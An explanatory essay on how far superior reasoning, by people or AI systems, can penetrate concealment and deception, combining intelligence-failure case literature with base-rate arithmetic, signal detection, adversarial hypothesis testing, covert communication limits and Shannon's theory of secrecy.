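# Whether superior inference can see through concealment, noise and deception in strategic settings

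## What the question is and how it can be tested

States try to learn what their rivals can do and what they plan to do. To stop them, the rivals hide weapons, disguise preparations for war and sometimes plant false evidence. Intelligence services therefore work from fragments of uneven quality, and they are often wrong. An inquiry usually follows a surprise attack or a badly mistaken estimate, and its members tend to assume that a more careful reader of the same reports would have found the right answer.

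In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1965) asked what American officials knew, and what they could have known, before the Japanese attack of 1941 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. What they knew is largely on record, but what they could have known is harder to establish, because it depends on how much more an imagined analyst with the same evidence and much better reasoning would have known. In this report, "analyst" means whoever draws the inference, whether a person, an agency or an AI system, and "concealer" means the side that hides or misrepresents its capabilities or intentions.

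### Better reasoning, more collection and leaders who listen

People who study intelligence failures usually recommend some mix of better reasoning, more intelligence collection and leaders who pay attention. These are easy to confuse because any of them might have averted the same disaster, but only better reasoning is directly relevant to how much a better analyst could work out.

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) examines two American failures: the CIA's slowness to see that the Shah of Iran might fall in 1979, and the mistaken belief before the 2003 war that Iraq had active weapons programmes. He insists on separating collection from analysis, because what one can expect of analysts depends on what they had to read. He also distinguishes what a service could have collected with the agents and equipment it had from what it might have collected if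 it had chosen differently years before, for instance by making the recruitment of sources inside Iraq a priority in the 1990s.

He judges the reasoning less harshly than most critics do. He thinks the analysts made real errors, but that correcting them would have made their judgments less certain without fundamentally changing their conclusions. This is one scholar's reading of two cases, and he says he cannot establish how typical they are. Still, it describes an outcome that inquiries rarely consider, in which the best reading of the evidence is more cautious than the analysts' own but still favors the wrong conclusion.

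The third remedy concerns what happens after the analyst has finished. *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (Nye, 1996) describes the problem from both sides. Nye had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the main American estimates, and had been a senior official in the Pentagon. At the Pentagon he received a book of intelligence each morning, and he sometimes struggled to find five minutes to read the two-page summary at the front. Leaders may also read a warning and reject it. A cleverer analyst would have made no difference in October 1964, when George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a memorandum questioning the American course in Vietnam. A magazine later printed it under the title "The Prophecy the President Rejected".

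Mixing up the remedies leads to bad inferences. If an inquiry finds that a spy in the enemy's cabinet would have revealed the plan, it has shown that a spy would have been valuable, but not whether a better mind could have worked out the plan from the reports already on file.

### Capabilities, intentions and the ways of hiding them

A capability is what an actor is able to do with its forces, weapons and resources. An intention is what the actor has decided or is inclined to do, and it may not yet be settled. The former intelligence official Gregory Treverton recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* that much American intelligence work during the Cold War concerned capabilities: how many missiles the Soviet Union had, where they were, how far they could fly and how accurately. Missiles are large and mostly last from one month to the next. Intentions, as Jervis points out, often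 exist only in a few heads and can change quickly.

The contrast is one of degree, because future capabilities depend on politics too. In 1996 Nye gave the example of an estimate that Iran would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon with its own resources. Iran could have made that estimate useless almost overnight by buying nuclear material and expert help from the collapsed Soviet Union on the black market.

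Analysts receive signal and noise mixed together. Signal is evidence that points to the true state of affairs, and noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. Wohlstetter's 1965 essay uses the terms in roughly this sense, in a passage reproduced by the business blog SKMurphy (2018). Whether a report is signal or noise depends on what turns out to be true, so an analyst cannot sort reports by those labels beforehand. For example, a report of troops moving south is signal if the attack comes in the south and noise if it comes in the north.

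Concealers can make the sorting harder in two ways. Concealment is withholding evidence of the truth, as when an army moves its tanks at night and parks them in barns. Deception is supplying evidence for something false, as when the army builds inflatable tanks somewhere else. Concealment leaves the analyst with too little evidence. Deception does too, and as Jervis notes, merely knowing that deception is possible makes accurate information less valuable, since an analyst who knows about inflatable tanks has to question sightings of real ones.

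In a 2007 book quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2007), the political scientist Richard Betts compared the position of soldiers and intelligence officers to Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces or moves. Most writers think the hider has the advantage. Richards Heuer, who applied experimental psychology to intelligence work, goes further in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* and argues that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. He attributes this to people's habit of fitting awkward new facts into the picture they already have, so that even a leak of the real plan often does the deceiver little harm. If he is right about the cause, there is some room for a better analyst, who might lack this habit.

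### Secrets and mysteries

There are also mysteries, questions that have no settled answer yet for anyone to hide. Nye contrasted these with secrets, which are hidden facts. His example of a secret was the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile, because a spy could steal that information. His example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year. Stealing Yeltsin's papers would not have settled that question, because Yeltsin did not know either.

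Treverton draws nearly the same distinction in Smithsonian magazine, with "puzzle" in place of "secret". He says a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, and the analyst can only identify the important ones and judge how they might combine. His examples show that the distinction can be hard to apply. He calls the plot behind the attacks of September 11, 2001 a mystery until the hijackers boarded their aircraft, because the clues were buried among too many other threats. Much of it was a secret by Nye's test, because the plotters had a plan that an informer among them could have disclosed, although whether it would succeed was still open. The difference matters because superior inference might find buried clues to an existing plan.

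The same question can also change from a mystery to a secret and back. Whether a government will invade is a mystery while it is still debating, becomes a secret once the leader signs the order, and may become a mystery again if the leader wavers. So an analyst who put the probability of invasion at 50 percent may have missed a decision already made, or may have accurately described a government that was still undecided. One usually needs the other side's records to tell which.

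### Uncertainty that no reasoning removes

Irreducible uncertainty is what stays unknown after the best possible use of the evidence available at the time. It is irreducible only relative to that evidence, so new evidence, such as a photograph, could reduce or eliminate it.

Suppose a neighbouring state moves three divisions to the border, and that such a movement is as probable before an exercise as before an attack. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is then 1. Learning of the movement therefore leaves the odds of an attack unchanged, whether a clerk or the most powerful AI system assesses it. Shifting the odds would take further evidence, such as an intercepted order to issue live ammunition and set up field hospitals, because such orders are much more common before attacks than before exercises.

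Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, distinguish two sources of this remaining doubt. Some questions, such as China's stance toward the United States in fifteen years, involve so many factors that nobody can foresee the answer. Others have an answer that analysts cannot obtain in practice. The state of Iran's nuclear programme was one example, because American intelligence had no direct access to the relevant officials and sites. Similarly, Osama bin Laden had been in hiding for ten years when President Obama authorised the raid, and American officials were still unsure where he was.

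A better analyst is therefore not always a more certain one, which makes analysts harder to score. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider an analyst in the spring of 2012 who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will still rule Syria at the end of the year. If her superiors count only correct predictions, she does best by saying he will stay, for an expected score of 0.6. If they instead score her by the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, an honest forecast of 60 and 40 percent has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so she still does better by pretending to be certain, which scores 0.6 on average. Penalizing the square of the error removes this incentive. The honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, compared with 0.40 for false certainty.

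Raw accuracy also misleads when the event is rare, because a forecaster can be right almost every time by always predicting that it won't happen. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year he told worried colleagues who predicted war that there would be none, and he was wrong only twice.

### Two classic positions

Modern discussion starts from Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of the attack. American intelligence could read Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. Wohlstetter argued that the attack still surprised the government because the signals were scattered among several agencies and lost among other signals that pointed elsewhere. HNN's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002), an essay by a historian, quotes her remark that there was plenty of evidence "to support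 all the wrong interpretations". She concluded that governments must accept uncertainty and make plans that work without guaranteed warning.

Her thesis leaves considerable room for a better analyst. Someone who could combine all the scattered reports and weigh each against every plausible plan would have had an advantage over any official of 1941. In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling saw less danger in unskilled reading than in "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on a few familiar threats, which is also a fault of reasoning. Whether correcting it would have been enough to identify the true plan depends on how strongly the reports, taken together, favoured that plan over the false ones, and the existence of the signals does not settle this.

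Betts (1978) was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he argued that no reorganisation can abolish intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow a disaster decay. He blamed major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less on analysts missing relevant data. The usual remedies also create problems. For example, an official assigned to argue the opposite case takes up a leader's time and may strengthen a wrong argument as easily as a right one.

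Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, sums up Betts's legacy as the paradox that accurate signals are always in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. The first claim doesn't show that anyone could have picked out those signals beforehand, because with enough reports on file, some will fit almost any outcome. The second claim is about failures as a class, so a particular failure may have been avoidable, and Betts's argument doesn't establish how often failures must occur. A much better analyst might halve the number of failures without contradicting his thesis.

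### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

Judging how much room there is for better inference requires looking back at what an analyst could have known, and people do this badly. The CIA (1999) published a review by Heuer of experiments on this. In one series, five groups of 20 people read the same short account of a struggle in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas. One group was not told the outcome, and the other four were told different outcomes. The group that was not told gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent. The group told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent, even though they were asked to judge from the account alone. Across six such experiments, with 547 people, being told that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its apparent probability. It also changed which facts subjects considered relevant, and asking them to answer as if they did not know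 the outcome made little difference.

The subjects were students. Heuer tried a small version of a related experiment on working analysts and called the results supportive but not clear-cut. He suggested that investigators ask themselves whether the opposite outcome would have looked just as predictable from the same information. Later work gives some support to remedies of this kind. The National Academies describe a procedure for countering hindsight bias that helped physicians make better use of what they knew. Someone who writes a case history knowing the ending is still likely to exaggerate how clear the signals were.

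Case histories also come from a skewed sample, because scholars and committees study disasters more than successes. Jervis warns that looking only at failures makes it impossible to test what caused them. If analysts ignored a contrary report before a failure, one needs to know how often they ignored contrary reports and turned out to be right. Some successes are also hard to see. Betts cites the case, raised by the historian Avi Shlaim, in which analysts predict an attack and the enemy, having lost surprise, cancels it, so a warning that worked is recorded as a false alarm.

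A proof does not depend on anyone's memory or on which cases historians chose. Mathematicians and game theorists can prove limits that hold for any analyst, however able, under stated assumptions. But those assumptions often include an opponent who calculates correctly, and real opponents sometimes miscalculate. Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for American estimates in 1962, said the board missed the Soviet decision to send missiles to Cuba because its members could not believe that Khrushchev would make such a mistake.

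Archives can show what the concealer had decided and when, which makes them the best check on both theory and case histories. But only some records are made public. When the CIA began reviewing old records for release, its officials started with material that was easy to declassify, such as travellers' photographs of the Soviet Union. Friedman and Zeckhauser had to drop 47 of the 426 entries in a public collection of American intelligence estimates, some because they were still heavily classified. Material from the most sensitive sources tends to be released last, and those sources may be the ones that determined the outcome.

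Experiments come closest to testing the question directly. Researchers can give different people, or different AI systems, the same information, record their answers before anyone knows the outcome, and measure how much the better reasoners gain. These experiments usually lack an opponent who is trying to hide the truth. A forecaster estimating whether a government will fall within the year faces real uncertainty, but generally nobody is forging documents to mislead that forecaster in particular. A gain measured under those conditions carries over to a contest against a deceptive opponent only if the same reasoning also copes with planted evidence, and checking that requires records of real deceptions.

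## Statistical limits on warning

Surprise attacks are rare, and their rarity limits how much an alarm can mean, even when nobody is trying to deceive the analyst. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong this limit is. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

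odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose attacks begin in 1 week in 1,000. This base rate, the frequency of attacks before considering specific evidence, corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. Suppose a warning system sounds an alarm before 95 percent of attacks (its detection rate) and in 2 percent of quiet weeks (its false-alarm rate). An alarm is then 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 times as probable before an attack as in a quiet week. Multiplying 1/999 by 47.5 gives the odds of an attack after an alarm, about 0.048, or a probability of about 4.5 percent.

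Counting weeks gives the same answer. In 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the system raises about 20 false alarms and an average of 0.95 true ones, or roughly 21 false alarms for each true one.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) works through the same problem for software that flags AI-written essays. Its hypothetical detector correctly classifies 95 percent of AI essays and 95 percent of human essays. If AI wrote 1 percent of all the essays, only about 16 percent of the flagged essays are AI-written, but that share rises to 95 percent if AI wrote half of them. Similarly, if a crisis raises the chance of an attack in a given week to 1 in 20, the alarm in the example above implies about a 71 percent chance of an attack.

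Nobody knows these rates precisely. At one attack in 1,000 weeks, it would take about 190 years to observe ten attacks, so analysts must estimate detection rates largely by judgment. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a model of when an analyst should issue a warning and applied it to the last ten days before Pearl Harbor. The part on Japanese intentions alone took 103 probability assessments. The possible movements of the carriers would have taken about 776 more, so Blum and Paté-Cornell generated most of those with a formula.

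### The trade between misses and false alarms

Evidence usually varies in strength, so someone has to decide how much is enough to raise the alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A doctor who acts when the probability of cancer exceeds 5 percent might detect 80 percent of cancers and wrongly alarm 20 percent of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 percent might raise those figures to 95 and 50 percent.

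A receiver-operating curve plots a warning system's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Engineers developed it for detecting electronic signals. Guessing gives a diagonal line, on which the two rates are equal. Better evidence or better reasoning bends the curve towards the corner where the system catches every attack and never raises a false alarm. Changing the threshold only moves the system along the same curve.

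The table shows three points on one curve for the imaginary warning system, assuming that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve in quiet weeks and a different one of equal width before attacks.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 1,000 weeks | Chance of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 73% | 0.1% | 1 | 42% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 20 | 4.5% |
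| Lenient | 99% | 10% | 100 | 1% |

The same analyst, with the same skill, could produce any of these records, so it is hard to judge analysts by their most famous mistakes. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) gives a naval example. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not treat an Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland suggests that the first disaster made commanders in the Gulf quicker to assume an attack. In laboratory experiments, people do move their thresholds when the consequences of errors change, but two incidents cannot establish that commanders in the Gulf did so.

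### When an alarm is worth heeding

The right threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability of an attack given all the evidence. Let B be the net benefit of a true warning, meaning the losses it averts minus the cost of responding, and let C be the cost of a false one, such as mobilizing for nothing. A warning gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worth giving when

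pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > C/B.

An analyst should warn when the odds of attack exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the net benefit of a true one. If that benefit is 50 times the cost, the threshold is only 0.02. The alarm in the example gives odds of 0.048, so leaders should heed it even though it has a 95 percent chance of being false. Over 1,000 weeks, responding to every alarm would cost about 20C in false alarms and bring 0.95 × 50C = 47.5C in benefits.

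An analyst who can see the evidence behind the alarm can do better still. Swets and colleagues present Peterson, Birdsall and Fox's 1954 formula for the best threshold. Under it, the system should warn when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against an attack multiplied by C/B. That product is 999/50 here, or about 20. At the middle threshold in the table, the weakest evidence that triggers an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 2. Raising the threshold until the weakest alarm reaches 20 gives a detection rate of 85 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent. Even then, an alarm means only about an 18 percent chance of attack.

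The ratio of 50 is only an assumption. It would be too low for many nuclear attacks, and too high if mobilizing might itself start a war.

Analysts can also wait for more evidence. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst compares the loss from warning now with the expected loss from waiting for another signal, and repeats the comparison each period. Waiting reduces the risk of a false alarm, but a warning that leaves too little time to respond counts as a miss. A better analyst might therefore help most by reaching the same conclusion a few days earlier.

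### Lost trust and cancelled attacks

The calculation so far treats each alarm separately, but people who have heard many false alarms may stop responding, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The harm from a false alarm should therefore include any loss of trust. In the example, the 4.5 percent alarm is no longer worth raising if lost trust increases that harm to about 2.4 times its original value.

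Leaders who understand the base rate have less reason to lose trust. If the system works exactly as described, its first 20 alarms still have about a 39 percent chance of all being false. If the system is useless, meaning its alarms are unrelated to attacks, the chance is about 98 percent. Twenty false alarms in a row are therefore only about 2.5 times as likely from a useless system as from a good one. They should make a leader somewhat more doubtful, but a leader who started out confident in the system should not abandon it. Real leaders may not reason this way.

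A warning can also prevent the attack it predicted, as in the case Shlaim raised, and this distorts the system's record. If an enemy plans ten attacks in 10,000 weeks, the system detects 9.5 of them on average. If the enemy calls off half of those after seeing the defender respond, the record will contain 43 false alarms for each true one, twice the actual ratio, and the recorded detection rate will fall from 95 to 90 percent. If the enemy calls off every detected attack, the system will have prevented 95 percent of the attacks, but its record will contain only false alarms and missed attacks.

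### A ceiling on every analyst

Costs determine where on the curve to operate, but the evidence itself determines how good the curve can be. Any rule for raising an alarm amounts to a list of observations that trigger it. Its detection rate is the probability of seeing something on the list before an attack, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of seeing something on the list in peacetime. The total variation distance is the largest gap between those two probabilities that any list can produce. It follows that

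detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

To calculate the distance, one takes the difference between the two probabilities of each possible observation, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the total. Suppose an analyst can see only three things:

| Observation | Probability before an attack | Probability in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| No unusual movement | 10% | 70% |
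| Troops move to the border | 60% | 28% |
| Troops move and draw live ammunition | 30% | 2% |

The differences are 60, 32 and 28 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 60 points. An analyst who raises the alarm at any troop movement detects 90 percent of attacks with a 30 percent false-alarm rate. The gap between those rates is 60 points, the largest that any person or machine can achieve with these observations.

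The same ceiling applies to telling any two sources apart. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues state an equivalent limit for detectors of machine-written text, which is that the two error rates must add up to at least one minus the total variation distance. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives the limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, and notes that a test based on the likelihood ratio reaches it. Schnell explains that perfect detection would require every observation that can occur under one hypothesis to be impossible under the other.

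Given these results, the warning system's rates in the first example look very optimistic. They differ by 93 points, so the probability distributions of evidence before attacks and in peacetime can overlap by at most 7 percent. An army that holds frequent exercises may produce much more overlap.

Even with a low ceiling, an analyst can occasionally be certain. Suppose the only useful evidence is a stolen attack order, which turns up before 1 percent of attacks and never in peacetime. The total variation distance is then one percentage point, but an analyst who sees the order can be sure an attack is planned.

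### What repeated observation adds

The ceiling depends on the evidence available, and further evidence can raise it. In the first example, the chance of attack after one alarm is 4.5 percent. A second independent alarm about the same week would raise it to 69 percent, and a third to 99 percent.

Weak evidence can also add up. Suppose a radio network is busy on 60 percent of days before an attack and on 40 percent of peacetime days. One day's traffic reveals little, but if 100 days were independent, an analyst who raised the alarm after 52 or more busy days would detect about 96 percent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent.

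The Chernoff–Stein lemma describes how fast this improvement goes. If an analyst keeps the rate of missed attacks below some fixed level, the lowest achievable false-alarm rate after n independent observations falls roughly as e^(−nD). Here D is the relative entropy, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when an attack is coming:

D = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of observation x before an attack, and Q(x) is its probability in peacetime. In the radio example, D is about 0.081, so in the long run each extra day cuts the achievable false-alarm rate by about 8 percent.

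If preparations for an attack look exactly like routine activity in everything the analyst can observe, P and Q are identical, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and D is zero. More observations don't help, and the best analyst does no better than someone guessing from the base rate. This holds only if the imitation is perfect. Enough independent observations would reveal any remaining difference, however small, but the attack might come before the analyst has them.

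Independent reports are also hard to get. Three reports that trace back to one official are closer to one report than to three. Blum and Paté-Cornell handle this by giving each source its own credibility, which the analyst updates as new reports arrive. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the analyst has to reassess everything it reported earlier.

### How much an ideal reasoner could extract

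None of this shows how close people come to the ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that they fall far short. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and notices stars changing brightness one at a time, once a second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. In about six weeks it receives some 4.2 million bits. After years of analysis, the two main theories are that the pattern depicts objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a kind of computer program. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on, scientists show new students the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the rest. A second picture arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to confirm the five-dimensional theory.

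Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He measures efficiency against Solomonoff induction, an idealized procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. He accepts that one bit of data cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit unrelated to a quantity provides no information about it.

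By this measure, warning of an attack requires very little information. Raising the odds from 1:999 to even takes about ten bits, and the alarm in the first example supplies more than half of that. Intelligence agencies collect far more data than this, so a reasoner that could find every relevant bit might do much better than people. But the story is a thought experiment and doesn't measure how many relevant bits people miss.

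The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied about fifteen years later that the apple claim is wrong or at least misleading. He grants that the first few frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds, but argues that the returns diminish quickly. Once a reasoner knows that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first frame adds little to the first twenty.

He also argues that the video cannot isolate the relevant force. The gravitational attraction between two apples half a meter apart is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. Many other theories fit the video, such as that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship or that the ground simply pulls on everything. Newton's explanation requires an enormous unseen mass below the frame, which makes it look more complicated than its rivals. Physicists found evidence favoring relativity over Newton in tiny discrepancies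 in Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight near the sun, neither of which appears in a video of apples.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about what it means to consider a hypothesis. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would give relativity a fairly high probability, and his objections to that are strong. They have less force against the weaker claim that relativity would be somewhere on the reasoner's list of hypotheses. That claim still matters for warning, because Schelling complained that officials before Pearl Harbor had too short a list. But an analyst who has listed the right plan also needs evidence that favors it over the others.

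### When the opponent chooses the evidence

At the end of his post, titotal reveals that the apple and grass pictures he had asked readers to study were generated by software that contained neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity. A reasoner who deduced the laws of physics from them would have been describing a world that someone else had invented. Intelligence analysts constantly face the possibility that someone has fabricated their evidence.

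The limits on information apply equally when an opponent is concealing something. So does Yudkowsky's claim that people waste evidence, at least for evidence that the concealer did not plant or control. But an observer can no longer assume that the source of the data stays the same regardless of who is watching. An army may change its radio procedures if it suspects that someone is listening, whereas a falling apple does not change its behavior because a physicist has learned to predict it. Preferring simple explanations also becomes risky, since a deceiver can supply a simple false one. Superior reasoning can also help the concealer. At the end of Yudkowsky's own story, the humans pretend to be stupid and the less intelligent aliens never suspect them.

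A detector can work very well on the population its designers studied and badly on another, so a concealer has every reason to move to a population they did not study. Software for detecting AI-written text is an example. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 percent, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors for one standardized exam and reported near-perfect results on it.

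An analyst can sometimes detect a coming attack even when the opponent controls some of the evidence. Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, study an opponent who sees all the previous observations and then chooses the probabilities behind the next one. Suppose a coin lands heads at most a third of the time in peacetime and at least two thirds of the time before an attack. However the opponent varies the coin within those ranges, telling peacetime from a coming attack is no harder than telling a coin that lands heads a third of the time from one that lands heads two thirds of the time. But suppose the coin is fair in peacetime, and before an attack the opponent can use either the one-third coin or the two-thirds coin. If the opponent picks between them at random with equal probability before each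 toss, the results follow the same pattern as a fair coin's, so no test can tell the difference.

Warning depends on whether preparing an attack forces the concealer to do something that no mixture of peacetime activities would produce. If it does, longer observation helps. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer who can keep watching until confident achieves a better combination of false-alarm and missed-detection rates than one who must stop after a fixed number of observations, even against an opponent who adapts. This result assumes no deadline, but in practice the observer must decide before the attack begins.

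Analysts can also change what they observe. Schnell points out that an examiner who can question a student, choosing each question in light of the last answer, may learn things they could never learn from the finished essay. Governments can similarly send a reconnaissance flight or demand an inspection. The new observations may have a much larger total variation distance than the original ones.

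## Mathematical limits on recovering secrets

A government that cannot send an inspector may still intercept the other side's messages. If the messages are encrypted, mathematics can establish with unusual precision what an analyst could learn from them. With some ciphers, the intercepted text lacks the information needed to identify the message, and no amount of reasoning can replace it. Most modern ciphers leave that information in the text, but extracting it would take far too long by any known method. A better reasoner might find a faster method, and in 2026 AI systems began to find some.

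### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, defined perfect secrecy in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. A cipher has this property if seeing the ciphertext, the enciphered form of the message, leaves the probability of every possible message unchanged:

P(message | ciphertext) = P(message)

Under perfect secrecy, a ciphertext is equally likely whichever message was sent. An analyst who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a message orders an attack will still think so after intercepting the ciphertext.

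No amount of computing power can break a correctly used one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a list of random letters as long as the message and use it only once. Counting A as 0 and Z as 25, the sender adds each letter of the pad to a letter of the message and subtracts 26 if the total exceeds 25. The pad XMCKLQ turns ATTACK into XFVKNA, and the pad UBQGAX turns DEFEND into the same string. There are about 309 million six-letter pads, all equally likely, and for each six-letter message, exactly one of them produces XFVKNA. A computer that tried every pad would therefore print every six-letter string, with nothing to indicate which one was sent.

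Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires the key to carry at least as much uncertainty as the message. A given key turns a given ciphertext back into only one message. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, some messages cannot lie behind the ciphertext, so the analyst can rule them out. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P, which is in bits. For a message M, ciphertext C and key K, his result follows in a few steps:

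H(M) = H(M|C) ≤ H(M,K|C) = H(K|C) ≤ H(K)

The first equality is the definition of perfect secrecy. Next, uncertainty about the message and key together is at least as large as uncertainty about the message alone. Anyone who has the ciphertext and the key can read the message, so the message adds nothing to the uncertainty about the key. Finally, seeing the ciphertext cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the key.

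Governments therefore have to deliver huge amounts of random key in advance, and codebreakers have sometimes exploited its reuse. Secrecy also does not prevent forgery. An enemy without the pad who correctly guesses that XFVKNA means ATTACK can alter the ciphertext so that it deciphers to DEFEND.

### How much text identifies a message

With a shorter key, the ciphertext reveals something about the message, and Shannon worked out roughly how much ciphertext an analyst needs to determine the key. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. It has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, which is about 88 bits of uncertainty.

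The analyst's advantage is that English is predictable. A random letter would carry about 4.7 bits, but a letter in ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the surrounding letters make some choices far more likely than others. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy. Wrong keys mostly produce gibberish, and each extra letter of ciphertext reduces the number of keys that still produce plausible English by a factor of about 2^3.2, or 9. The unicity distance is the length at which only about one solution remains:

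unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

This is an average. Many messages usually fit a ciphertext of ten letters, and even an ideal analyst could only rank them by plausibility, while at 40 letters almost always only one fits. With a one-time pad, the possibilities never narrow to one message, because each additional letter adds 4.7 bits of new key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy. Senders who use shorter keys can increase the unicity distance by compressing their messages before encrypting them, which removes much of the redundancy.

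### Processing cannot add information

Most intelligence reaches the analyst after other people have selected, translated and summarized it. The data-processing inequality limits what anyone can recover at the end of such a chain. Let X be the enemy's decision, Y a report about it, and Z anything derived from the report alone. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another.

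Suppose a general is equally likely to have chosen to attack or to wait, which is one bit of uncertainty. An informant who reports the choice correctly 90 percent of the time provides about 0.53 bits. If a radio operator then reverses 10 percent of the reports at random, the relayed reports are correct only 82 percent of the time and provide about 0.32 bits. No analyst who sees only the relayed reports can recover the lost information.

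The same limit applies to software that sharpens a blurred satellite photograph. It may make a real feature easier to see, but any detail that was not in the original comes from other pictures the software learned from. Those pictures can be useful evidence about what missile sites usually look like, but they cannot show whether this site has a missile on it. An analyst with wide background knowledge can therefore do better than one without it, but only because that knowledge is additional evidence.

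### Hiding that a message exists

A spy may need to hide that she is transmitting at all. In 2013, Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley worked out how much someone can send over a noisy radio channel without a listener noticing. Over n uses of the channel, she can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the listener becomes almost certain to detect her or the receiver can no longer read her messages.

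This square-root law follows from the relative entropy described in the previous section. A faint signal of power p changes the noise so little that each use of the channel gives the listener evidence proportional to p². Over n uses the evidence grows as np², so the sender must reduce the power in proportion to 1/√n to stay hidden. The amount of information she can send is proportional to np, and therefore to √n.

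Similar arithmetic applies to an army that hides its preparations in routine activity. Suppose the number of supply convoys on a road varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of ten. One extra convoy a day for 100 days adds 100 convoys, which is one standard deviation of the 100-day total. If the daily numbers follow a bell curve, an analyst who counts every convoy and knows the usual average can achieve a detection rate at most 38 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Hiding 1,000 extra convoys equally well would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

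Large preparations are therefore hard to hide in steady background noise. An army can hide much more if the analyst does not know what is normal, for example because the army holds exercises of unpredictable size.

### Secrets that depend on slow computation

The limits described so far apply however fast the analyst can calculate. Modern encryption usually offers much weaker protection, which depends on the analyst's computing power being limited. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, can use a 128-bit key. English text stored at eight bits per character has about 6.5 bits of redundancy per character, so roughly 20 encrypted characters are in principle enough to identify the key. But a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

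Such a message stays secret only while nobody knows a good enough shortcut for decrypting it, and people sometimes find one. Before AI took part in this work, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

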